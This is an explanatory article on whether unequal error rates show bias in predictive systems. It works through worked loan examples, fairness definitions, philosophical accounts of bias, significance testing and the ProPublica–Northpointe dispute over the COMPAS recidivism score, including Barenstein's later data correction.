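# Unequal error rates as the test of bias in predictive systems

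## How a prediction can be wrong, and how errors are counted by group

A predictive system uses the facts on file about a person to guess a missing fact, and every such system is sometimes wrong. Banks use them to guess who will fail to repay a loan, courts to guess who will commit another crime, and hospitals to guess who has a disease. Many are now machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, but a points table on paper also counts.

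Every predictive system misjudges some people, so a mistake alone does not show that a system is biased. On one influential view, a system is biased if it wrongly flags, or wrongly clears, members of one group more often than members of another. The view became prominent in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending for US courts, wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the current literature to that dispute. Following it takes a little arithmetic, and the main difficulty is knowing which number to divide by which.

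### From a score to a yes or no

Most systems work in two steps. First they produce a score, often a number between 0 and 1, meant to express how likely the person is to have the trait. Then someone picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone whose score lies above it and clears everyone else. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, illustrates this with the body mass index. Weight divided by the square of height gives a score, and a doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes has turned that score into a yes or no, though the result may be a poor predictor.

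The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score is an accurate probability of default. If refusing a good borrower is exactly as bad as lending to a bad one, a threshold of one half minimizes the total harm. If refusing a good borrower is three times as bad, the best threshold rises to three quarters. For a given score, a higher threshold means fewer people are wrongly flagged and more are wrongly cleared, so setting the threshold also sets the mix of errors.

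### The four possible results

A yes-or-no prediction about a yes-or-no fact can turn out in four ways.

| | Has the trait | Does not have the trait |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive | False positive (wrongly flagged) |
| **Cleared** | False negative (wrongly cleared) | True negative |

"Positive" here means only that the system predicts the trait, whether or not the trait is welcome, and this causes a good deal of confusion. An applicant who wrongly loses an opportunity is a false negative in hiring, where the trait is usually being a good worker, but a false positive in lending, where the trait is usually defaulting.

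Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups, and we know which applicants would repay a loan. In group A, 400 would default, and the system flags 300 of them. It also flags 120 of the 600 who would repay. In group B, 200 would default, and the system flags 150 of them. It also flags 160 of the 800 who would repay.

| | A: would default | A: would repay | B: would default | B: would repay |
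|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 300 | 120 | 150 | 160 |
| **Cleared** | 100 | 480 | 50 | 640 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 200 | 800 |

Every rate in the debate is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by another.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of everyone in the group, the share who have the trait | 400/1,000 = 40% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Of everyone in the group, the share flagged, rightly or wrongly | 420/1,000 = 42% | 310/1,000 = 31% |
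| False positive rate | Of those without the trait, the share wrongly flagged | 120/600 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
| False negative rate | Of those with the trait, the share wrongly cleared | 100/400 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Positive predictive value | Of those flagged, the share who have the trait | 300/420 = 71% | 150/310 = 48% |
| Negative predictive value | Of those cleared, the share who do not have the trait | 480/580 = 83% | 640/690 = 93% |

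This table leaves out overall accuracy because it conceals too much. The system is correct for 78% of group A and 79% of group B, but these figures don't establish that it treats the groups equally or performs well. A bank that approved every applicant in group B without assessing them would be correct 80% of the time, with a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%.

The false positive rate is the measure that people most often get wrong. It is the share of people without the trait, here the applicants who would repay, who are wrongly predicted to have it. It is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, which is the share of people predicted to have the trait who do not have it, or 100% minus the positive predictive value. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this second definition for the false positive rate, although the same entry elsewhere correctly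 describes the COMPAS complaint as a comparison among people who did not reoffend. In the loan example, the false positive rate is 20% for both groups, but the mistaken definition would give 29% and 52%, making a system with equal error rates look very unequal. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the formulas with their denominators, and any reported "false positive rate" is worth checking against such a list.

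### Three things to compare across groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness. *Classification* sorts them into three families, and each family gives a different answer for the loan example.

The simplest test compares selection rates, which differ here because the bank flags 42% of group A and 31% of group B. Equal selection rates are called independence, demographic parity or statistical parity. The test's main weakness is that it doesn't measure whether the flags are correct. A company could pass by hiring the same proportion of applicants from each group, even if it chose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

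A second family compares error rates. A system has equal error rates when its false positive rate is the same for every group and its false negative rate is too. The technical literature calls this condition equalized odds or separation. The bank meets it exactly. An applicant who would repay has a one in five chance of being wrongly refused, whichever group she belongs to.

The third family concerns reliability, or how far a reader can trust a given prediction. Predictive parity requires that being flagged, or being cleared, is equally likely to be correct in each group. The bank fails this test by a wide margin, since a flag is right 71% of the time in group A and less than half the time in group B. This happens because the base rates differ. Group B has fewer defaulters to catch and more good borrowers to flag by mistake, so the same error rates of 20% and 25% make a larger share of its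 flags wrong.

Let F stand for being flagged, T for having the trait and G for the group. Selection rates are P(F | G), the probability of a flag given the group. Error rates come from P(F | T, G), the probability of a flag given the group and the truth. Reliability is P(T | F, G), the probability of the trait given the group and the flag. The last two differ only in that F and T are swapped, but they matter to different people. A good borrower wants to know how likely she was to be turned away. The loan officer, who can see the flag but not who is a good borrower, wants to know how far to trust it. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot in general make both error rates and reliability equal across groups, as the section on mathematical proofs explains.

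US courts and agencies concerned with disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful because of its effects, have looked mainly at selection rates. The best-known standard is the four-fifths rule, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 hiring guidelines. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). The employer can still defend the procedure by validating it, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance. "Selection" in this rule means getting the job, so the nearest equivalent for the bank is approval. The bank approves 58% of group A and 69% of group B. The first figure is 84% of the second, which would pass, and calculating it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. There was no comparable legal test for unequal error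 rates when Makhlouf and colleagues surveyed the field.

Even the comparison of selection rates lost official backing in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its lending rules, effective July 21, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* page now states that the federal credit-discrimination statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A court challenge is pending, with briefing scheduled into January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). In hiring, the Justice Department concluded in June that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

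### Scores, calibration and the choice of threshold

A score can also be reliable before anyone applies a threshold. It is calibrated if it matches how often the trait occurs, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the trait. Calibration within groups means that this holds separately in each group, such as group A and group B. Calibration describes all the people with a given score taken together. It does not establish that any one person who scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of having the trait, because people with the same score may differ in ways that the score does not reflect.

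A system can be calibrated within groups and still fail predictive parity, though writers sometimes treat the two as the same requirement. Suppose the bank's threshold was 0.35, and every applicant it flagged had a score of either 0.8 or 0.4.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 330 applicants, of whom 264 would default | 65 applicants, of whom 52 would default |
| 0.4 | 90 applicants, of whom 36 would default | 245 applicants, of whom 98 would default |

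In both groups, 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 would default, as would 40% of those with a score of 0.4. The totals match the original example, with 300 defaulters among 420 flagged applicants in group A and 150 among 310 in group B. A flag is still right 71% of the time in group A and 48% in group B. This is because most flagged applicants in group A scored far above the threshold and most in group B scored just above it, a difference the yes-or-no flag doesn't record.

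Error rates can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose the bank in this example raises the threshold to 0.5, so that it refuses only the applicants at 0.8. In group A the false positive rate falls from 20% to 11% and the false negative rate rises from 25% to 34%. In group B the false positive rate falls to about 2% and the false negative rate rises to 74%. The two groups' error rates were equal and are now very unequal, although the score has not changed. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a result at one threshold may mislead where the threshold moves with circumstances, as it does when lenders tighten credit in a bad year, and they suggest testing calibration instead. A claim that a system has equal error rates should at least include the threshold at which they were measured.

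### Future events and present facts

So far we have supposed that we know who would default. How realistic that is depends on what the system is trying to predict.

Some systems identify a fact that is already settled, such as whether the person holding a phone is its owner or whether a patient has a disease. Someone can check the answer, at least in principle, and mark the system right or wrong in each case. Other systems predict an event that has not happened yet, such as a default or a new crime, and it is harder to say what counts as a mistake. If a system gives ten people a score of 0.7 and seven of them go on to reoffend, the score was accurate. The other three count as errors only if someone treats a score of 0.7 as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

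Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome or hide it. If a college predicts that a student will drop out and gives her extra help, she may stay. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether he would have repaid. Our bank could therefore fill in only the bottom row of its table, the row for cleared applicants. It would learn that 100 of the 580 people it approved in group A defaulted, and 50 of the 690 in group B. That would show how reliable its approvals are, but not its false positive or false negative rate in either group, since both depend on how the refused applicants would have behaved. Anyone who reports those rates for a lender must either estimate the missing row or find a period when the lender approved people it would normally refuse.

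Error rates are also harder to interpret when the recorded outcome is itself somebody's opinion. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of college admissions. A system that predicts which applicants will graduate with high marks can be checked against their actual marks a few years later. But a system that predicts which applicants the college will admit can only be checked against the decisions of past admissions officers, so its error rate measures how often it disagrees with those decisions.

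## Conceptual analysis: why error alone is not bias

The view that unequal error rates make a system biased rests on a short argument, which its supporters seldom write out. In full it runs like this:

1. Every imperfect predictor misjudges some people.
2. If misjudging people were enough for bias, every imperfect predictor would be biased.
3. Some imperfect predictors are not biased.
4. So bias must lie in how a system's errors are distributed.
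5. The distribution that matters is the one across groups such as race or sex.
6. So a system is biased if it wrongly flags, or wrongly clears, members of one such group more often than members of another.

The first two lines are hard to dispute. The third is a claim about how we use the word "biased". Someone could reject it and call every imperfect system biased, but the word would then no longer distinguish a lender that turns people away for their surnames from one that occasionally misreads a form. The gap in the argument is at line 4, because lines 1 to 3 show that error is not enough for bias but leave open whether bias has to involve errors at all.

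### Random, systematic and unfair

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished error from bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), two decades before the COMPAS dispute. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair when the system denies someone a good, or gives them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

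The main example is an automated credit adviser. It is biased if it systematically gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname has no bearing on credit. Marking down people who consistently fail to pay their bills is not bias, because a lender has good reason to care about that.

Suppose a random glitch corrupts one applicant's record and lowers her rating, and she happens to have an ethnic surname. Friedman and Nissenbaum accept that she has suffered unfair discrimination, but they call the system error-prone rather than biased because the glitch could have affected anyone. If it happened again, neither she nor others of her ethnicity would be especially likely to suffer.

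Friedman and Nissenbaum's last case is a fault in the Patriot missiles that US forces used against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot used its internal clock to predict a Scud's position, and the predictions grew less accurate the longer the system ran. The fault contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans at Dhahran. It was systematic, but they do not count it as bias because it involved no unfairness.

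Philosophers disagree about whether bias requires unfairness. Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. On this account, a basketball referee who makes wrong calls at random is incompetent but unbiased, much like the glitch. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies with a referee who always penalises the attacker for a collision that is the defender's fault, and does so equally often for both teams. He departs from the rules systematically, so Kelly's account makes him biased, yet most people would say he is just bad at the job. Kelly's defence against such examples is that he wants to capture the theoretically important notion near our everyday one, even if the two differ in marginal cases. The reviewer's objection seems right for predictive systems. A credit model that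 overstates everyone's risk by five percentage points is also systematically wrong, but nobody would accuse it of favouring one group.

### Statistical bias and moral bias

A statistician would still call that credit model biased. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) defines statistical bias as the expected difference between an estimate and the truth. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams heavy is biased in this sense, while one whose readings vary around the right weight is only imprecise. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, starts from the same idea but adds that the statistical sense does not cover the full range of risks.

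Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, distinguishes this neutral sense of "bias" from what Friedman and Nissenbaum call "bias of moral import", meaning unfair discrimination. Kelly similarly distinguishes a neutral sense of the word from a pejorative one, though Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a neutral sense at all.

Neither kind of bias implies the other. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. If racism at the university holds some students back, a model that fits the records well will predict less success for them. The model may have no statistical bias, but using it to decide whom to admit would perpetuate the racism.

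Statistical bias can also lead to moral bias. Stinson's examples include blood-oxygen monitors that manufacturers calibrated on lighter skin and that often miss dangerous readings in patients with darker skin. One common cause is building the version that is most accurate on average. Suppose 900 of a device's 1,000 users have light skin. A version that is right for 95% of them and for 60% of the other 100 is right for 91.5% of users overall. A designer who looks only at the average will choose it over a version that is right for 91% of each group.

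### From unreasonable grounds to unequal rates

Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias depends on the grounds for a decision and does not mention error rates. If we learn that the credit adviser marks down applicants with ethnic surnames, we can tell that it is biased without counting its mistakes.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, used the term "disparate mistreatment" for misclassification rates that differ between groups. Discrimination law already recognized disparate treatment, where a decision changes when only the person's group changes, and disparate impact, which concerns only outcomes. Zafar and colleagues argued that disparate impact can mislead when we know who really had the trait being predicted, because a group with more defaulters will properly be refused more loans. Comparing error rates avoids that problem.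 They thought disparate impact was still the better test where the only records are past human decisions that may be prejudiced, as in much hiring.

The term "disparate mistreatment" is broader than unequal error rates as defined here. It covers five rates, including the share of flags that are wrong, and the choice among them depends on the application. The first example given for it compares how often stops of people of each race turned up a weapon in the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme. This example compares positive predictive values, so a report of "disparate mistreatment" may describe a failure of predictive parity.

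Two of the systems in their toy example also show how poorly error rates can reflect the grounds for a decision. Each system decides whether to stop six pedestrians on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon.

| Pedestrian | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Armed | Gender-blind system | Gender-sensitive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Man 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Stop | Let pass |
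| Man 3 | No | Yes | No | Stop | Stop |
| Woman 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Woman 2 | Yes | No | No | Stop | Stop |
| Woman 3 | No | No | Yes | Let pass | Let pass |

The gender-blind system stops anyone who has a bulge or is near a crime scene. It misses one of the two armed women and neither of the armed men, so its false negative rates are 50% for women and 0% for men, which counts as disparate mistreatment. The gender-sensitive system has equal error rates, because it misses one armed person of each sex and stops the one unarmed person of each sex. But it stops the unarmed Woman 2 and lets the armed Man 2 go, although they have the same bulge and are the same distance from the crime scene. Zafar and colleagues call this system unfair too, because it involves disparate treatment. They offered unequal error rates as one form of unfairness among several, which is a weaker claim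 than line 4 of the argument.

### Other places where bias could lie

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, distinguish three kinds of formal definition of fairness. Under the first, a system is unfair if it uses race, sex or a stand-in for them. Under the second, it is unfair if its error rates differ between groups. Under the third, it is unfair if the same score means different things for different groups, as when a 10% risk of default corresponds to a higher real risk in one group than in another. Someone who defines bias in the first or third way can accept lines 1 to 3 and still reject line 4.

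They also have a reason to reject it, because error rates can differ when nothing is wrong with the score. Suppose the bank has two new groups of 1,000 loan applicants, C and D. Every applicant's score is exactly her probability of defaulting, and the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6, refused | 500 applicants, of whom 300 would default | 200 applicants, of whom 120 would default |
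| Score 0.1, approved | 500 applicants, of whom 50 would default | 800 applicants, of whom 80 would default |
| False positive rate | 200/650 = 31% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 50/350 = 14% | 80/200 = 40% |

The bank treats applicants with the same risk the same way, but good borrowers in group C are still three times as likely to be refused, entirely because group C has more people at 0.6. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. They argue that we should expect an accurate score to produce different error rates whenever the distribution of risk differs between groups. To equalize the error rates, the bank would have to treat some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse.

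The good borrowers in group C may still have a complaint, but it needs a separate argument. The example also assumes that scores are exact probabilities, which real scores are not. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that the records behind a score may be distorted, as when the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offence. A score that predicts arrests will then overstate how often Black people offend, and a difference in error rates might be a sign of this distortion.

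Locating bias in the grounds of a decision or in what scores mean also runs into counterexamples. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that female defendants are usually less likely than male defendants with similar records to go on to commit a violent crime. A score that ignores sex can therefore overstate women's risk, and some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for this reason. A rule against using sex as a ground would hurt women in this case. Similarly, a bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If people of all races in a neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores would mean the same for everyone. The bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas, which is close to the illegal practice of redlining.

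### Which groups count

Line 5 covers only groups defined by features such as race and sex. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) argues that this restriction is a mistake. Suppose a parole system relied on arrest records that exaggerated the offending of left-handed people. No law protects left-handers as a group, but they could not apply for parole anywhere else, and the paper concludes that the system would wrong them. It proposes a stricter standard, "error fairness", which requires a system's errors to be unrelated to any feature of the people it judges. An auditor would test for this on cases the system had not trained on, by measuring how much of the variation in its errors can be explained by people's recorded features.

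If every group counts, every imperfect system fails the test. After the fact, we can always find some combination of age, postcode and income that picks out mostly people the system got wrong, and that group's error rate will be far above everyone else's. The paper concedes that perfect error fairness may be impossible and offers it as a goal. Comparing what scores mean for different groups has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu that no score can be calibrated for every group its subjects belong to unless it is perfectly accurate.

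The better defence of line 5 is moral. Even *From fair predictions to just decisions?* agrees that some attributes matter more than others, because of past injustice and because people with them lose out in many areas of life. If a parole board misjudges left-handed people, by contrast, a bank is unlikely to do the same.

Groups that look innocent can also coincide with familiar ones, such as racial groups. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson calls this arguably racial discrimination. Nobody had predicted anything about these pupils, so there was no error rate to compare, and the case also counts against line 4. Stinson contrasts it with a university exam hall where nearly all of the 80 or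 so students with Z surnames were Asian. Alphabetical order had grouped these students by race too, but they were not disadvantaged, because they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

### Telling a systematic difference from chance

Observed error rates will almost never be identical, even between two groups that plainly matter. Suppose a bank has records on 200 people from each of two groups, none of whom defaulted, and its system wrongly flagged 20 in one group and 28 in the other. The false positive rates are 10% and 14%, so a journalist could truthfully write that the system wrongly flags one group 40% more often.

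To judge the gap, we need to know how much it would vary by luck. If both groups really had the same false positive rate, our best estimate of it would be 48 out of 400, or 12%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance gap between two samples like these, is then

√(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.032,

or a little over 3 percentage points. The observed gap of 4 points is about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, more than one time in five. Statisticians usually look for about two standard errors, which here would take 34 wrong flags in the second group instead of 28. With 2,000 people in each group and the same two rates, the gap would be nearly four standard errors, and luck would be a poor explanation.

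This is a numerical version of Friedman and Nissenbaum's question about the glitch, which was whether the same people would suffer if it happened again. "Chance" here means variation in who applies, because a program given the same applicants will usually make the same mistakes. We use the calculation to judge whether a new batch of applicants would be likely to show a similar gap.

American courts have used the same reasoning about hiring. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), fewer than 2% of the district's teachers were Black, compared with 15.4% in the surrounding labour market. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed a test for whether a gap was too large to be due to chance.

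Chance tends to produce larger gaps between the highest and lowest error rates when there are more groups. Suppose there are ten groups with 50 good borrowers each, and the system's true false positive rate is 10% in all of them. The highest and lowest observed rates will still differ by about 13 points on average. Lum and colleagues show that the usual measures of group differences are statistically biased upward. For example, the expected value of the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average variance due to sampling, so on average noise makes a system look more unequal than it is. In a widely used set of income data, some groups defined by race and gender together have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. When Lum and colleagues corrected for the noise in a test on these data, differences that had looked statistically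 significant no longer did. Auditors sometimes leave out small groups instead, but that can exclude the people they most need to check on.

A significance test cannot settle whether a system is biased. A real difference may not reach significance in a small sample, and even a trivial one will in a very large sample. With a million good borrowers in each group, error rates of 10.0% and 10.2% would be almost five standard errors apart. Even a difference that is certainly real may not be unfair, as the bank's treatment of groups C and D was meant to show.

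### Treating like cases alike

Most people who compare groups, whichever rate they prefer, appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The principle applies only to what Joel Feinberg called comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others fare. It also gives no guidance until someone specifies which similarities matter. A basketball team that signs the better players treats people differently without being biased, and airport security screens everyone's bags although some passengers pose less risk.

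The principle has two main readings for predictive systems. Under the first, people are alike if they have the same actual outcome. Two borrowers who would both repay should face the same chance of refusal, whatever their group, and so should two who would both default. This gives equal error rates. Under the second, people are alike if they have the same score, and they should be equally likely to have the trait, which calibration within groups guarantees. The bank's scores for groups C and D pass the second test exactly, but its refusals fail the first.

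Equal error rates compare people by what they actually do, and two people who both repay a loan may have looked very different beforehand. Having the same outcome is easy to confuse with having the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes equal error rates as a way of giving the same score to people who are equally likely to reoffend. But the bank treated equally risky people the same, and its error rates were still unequal.

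That is also the main difficulty with the outcome reading. When the bank decides, it does not know who will repay, so it cannot group applicants on that basis. Defenders of this reading can answer that the requirement applies to the system's record over many cases, which an auditor can check once the outcomes are known. The score reading avoids this problem because the bank can see every score. But the bank also chooses what goes into the score, so it partly decides who counts as alike. If it scores by neighbourhood alone, a careful saver and her insolvent neighbour count as alike, and refusing them both satisfies the requirement.

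## Court records: the dispute over the COMPAS risk score

Unequal error rates became a public test of bias through one set of court records from Broward County, Florida. The records concern COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. When the Broward jail books someone, the person answers a questionnaire, and COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. None of the questionnaire's 137 items is about race. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, said in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items do not affect the risk score.

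Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but judges elsewhere also saw them at sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that began the dispute, describes a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, and the defence agreed. The judge looked at the man's COMPAS scores, overturned the deal and sent him to state prison for two years.

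### How the journalists counted errors

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people COMPAS assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and looked up their criminal records through April 1, 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 of these matches, just under 4% were wrong.

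According to Northpointe's guide, the score is meant to predict a new offence within two years. The journalists could not observe offences, so they counted new arrests in that time. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. Northpointe had also used arrests in a 2009 study of the score. The analysis of errors covers 7,214 people, each of whom either had a new arrest within two years or had spent at least two years out of custody without one.

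COMPAS gives a score and not a yes or no, so ProPublica had to choose a threshold. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide said that both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. These are the counts for Black and white defendants:

| | Black: new arrest | Black: no new arrest | White: new arrest | White: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
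| **Flagged (medium or high)** | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| **Cleared (low)** | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| **Total** | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

The false positive rate is 44.8% (805/1,795) for Black defendants, which the article printed as 44.9%, and 23.5% (349/1,488) for white defendants. The false negative rate is higher for white defendants, at 47.7% (461/966), than for Black defendants, at 28.0% (532/1,901). *Predicting Crime*, a chapter of the online course Elements of Data Science, reproduces all these counts from the published data.

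Gaps of this size cannot be due to chance, since the difference in false positive rates is about 13 standard errors by the calculation in the previous section. The difference also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. When ProPublica counted only high scores as a flag, both false positive rates fell, but the rate for Black defendants was then three times the rate for white defendants, at 16% against 5%.

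ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests. This is weaker evidence because the remaining gap may reflect facts the adjustment left out, such as education and employment, which Northpointe told the journalists its formula includes.

### Northpointe's reply

Three of Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied that July with *COMPAS Risk Scales*. They used the same data but calculated the error rate among the people COMPAS had flagged. Among them, 805 of 2,174 Black defendants (37%) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41%) had no new arrest. So the flags were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

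Both sides had counted the same wrongly flagged people and divided by different totals.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 805 | 349 |
| As a share of everyone with no new arrest | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| As a share of everyone flagged | 805/2,174 = 37.0% | 349/854 = 40.9% |

The two measures disagree because the base rates differ, as they did for the bank's groups A and B. Of the Black defendants, 51% had a new arrest, compared with 39% of the white defendants. The next section proves that an imperfect tool cannot in general avoid this disagreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which still uses the case to teach the subject, concludes that both sides were right. Their arithmetic was right, but that doesn't settle which figure measures bias. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar and criminologist, studied the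 rhetoric of the dispute and lists the choice of which error to report as the first rhetorical strategy.

COMPAS only approximately passes Northpointe's own test. Among the defendants it flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, a gap of almost exactly two standard errors. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which tests a new auditing method on the COMPAS data, finds the difference statistically significant. The gap is wider among the defendants COMPAS rated low, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. Because Black defendants had new arrests more often under both labels, the labels slightly understated their risk when judged as predictions of arrest.

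The company's other main defence was that COMPAS ranks defendants equally well in both groups. The usual measure of this is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. For COMPAS, the AUC is about 0.69 among both Black and white defendants.

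Equal AUCs are weak evidence against bias, because each AUC measures only how well the scores rank people of the same race. If someone added two points to every Black defendant's score and let the scale run to 12, the AUC for Black defendants would still be 0.69 because their order would not change, but many more of them would be above the threshold.

Northpointe also accused the journalists of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers with likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest. COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 44.8% of those who did not, a ratio of 1.6. For white defendants the ratio is 2.2. ProPublica concluded that a flagged white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant, but its table shows the reverse, with rates of 59% for flagged white defendants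 and 63% for flagged Black defendants. A flag raises the odds more for white defendants, but they start from lower odds.

### The criminologists' objections

The best-known independent criticism came in September 2016 from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. One of the three worked for the office that administers the federal courts. They feared that a faulty study would discredit risk assessment just when it might help reduce the prison population, though they said they were not endorsing COMPAS.

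Flores and colleagues objected mainly that ProPublica had ignored an existing standard. In educational and psychological testing, a test is biased if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups. They applied this standard to 5,278 of the Broward defendants and found that Black and white defendants at the same level of risk had fairly similar rates of new arrest.

| COMPAS label | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
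|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve predictions of who would have a new arrest. This is close to calibration within groups. We would also expect this result if the Broward defendants resembled the bank's groups C and D, whose error rates differed only because more people in one group had high scores.

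Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That objection seems to apply better to Broward County, which used the scores on people awaiting trial, than to anyone who checked the scores against outcomes.

A more serious objection is that COMPAS assigns a level of risk and does not predict that any defendant will reoffend. About 55% of medium-risk defendants were arrested again, and the other 45% count as errors only because ProPublica treated a medium score as a prediction of reoffending.

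A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to object to a "high risk" label if a judge acts on it. But the error table does not show what judges did. Its 805 false positives are people who received an unfavourable label and were not arrested again, and some of them may have been released the same day.

Flores and colleagues also recalculated the error rates and found the same pattern. When they counted medium and high scores as a flag, the false positive rate was 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When they counted only high scores, the rates were 14% and 5%. They accepted that the error rates were unequal but disputed that this was evidence of bias.

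### A mistake that both sides missed

Three years later, the economist Barenstein plotted the dates of the defendants' COMPAS assessments and found an error in the data (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). The records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped the people assessed after that date who had no new arrest, but it had kept the 998 who had one. This inflated the share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both used ProPublica's files without noticing the error.

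| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest and all 998 extra people had one. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra people, almost the same share as among the other defendants with a new arrest. The correction raises the figures Northpointe relied on. In the corrected data, 45% of flagged Black defendants and 51% of flagged white defendants had no new arrest, compared with the 37% and 41% the company had reported.

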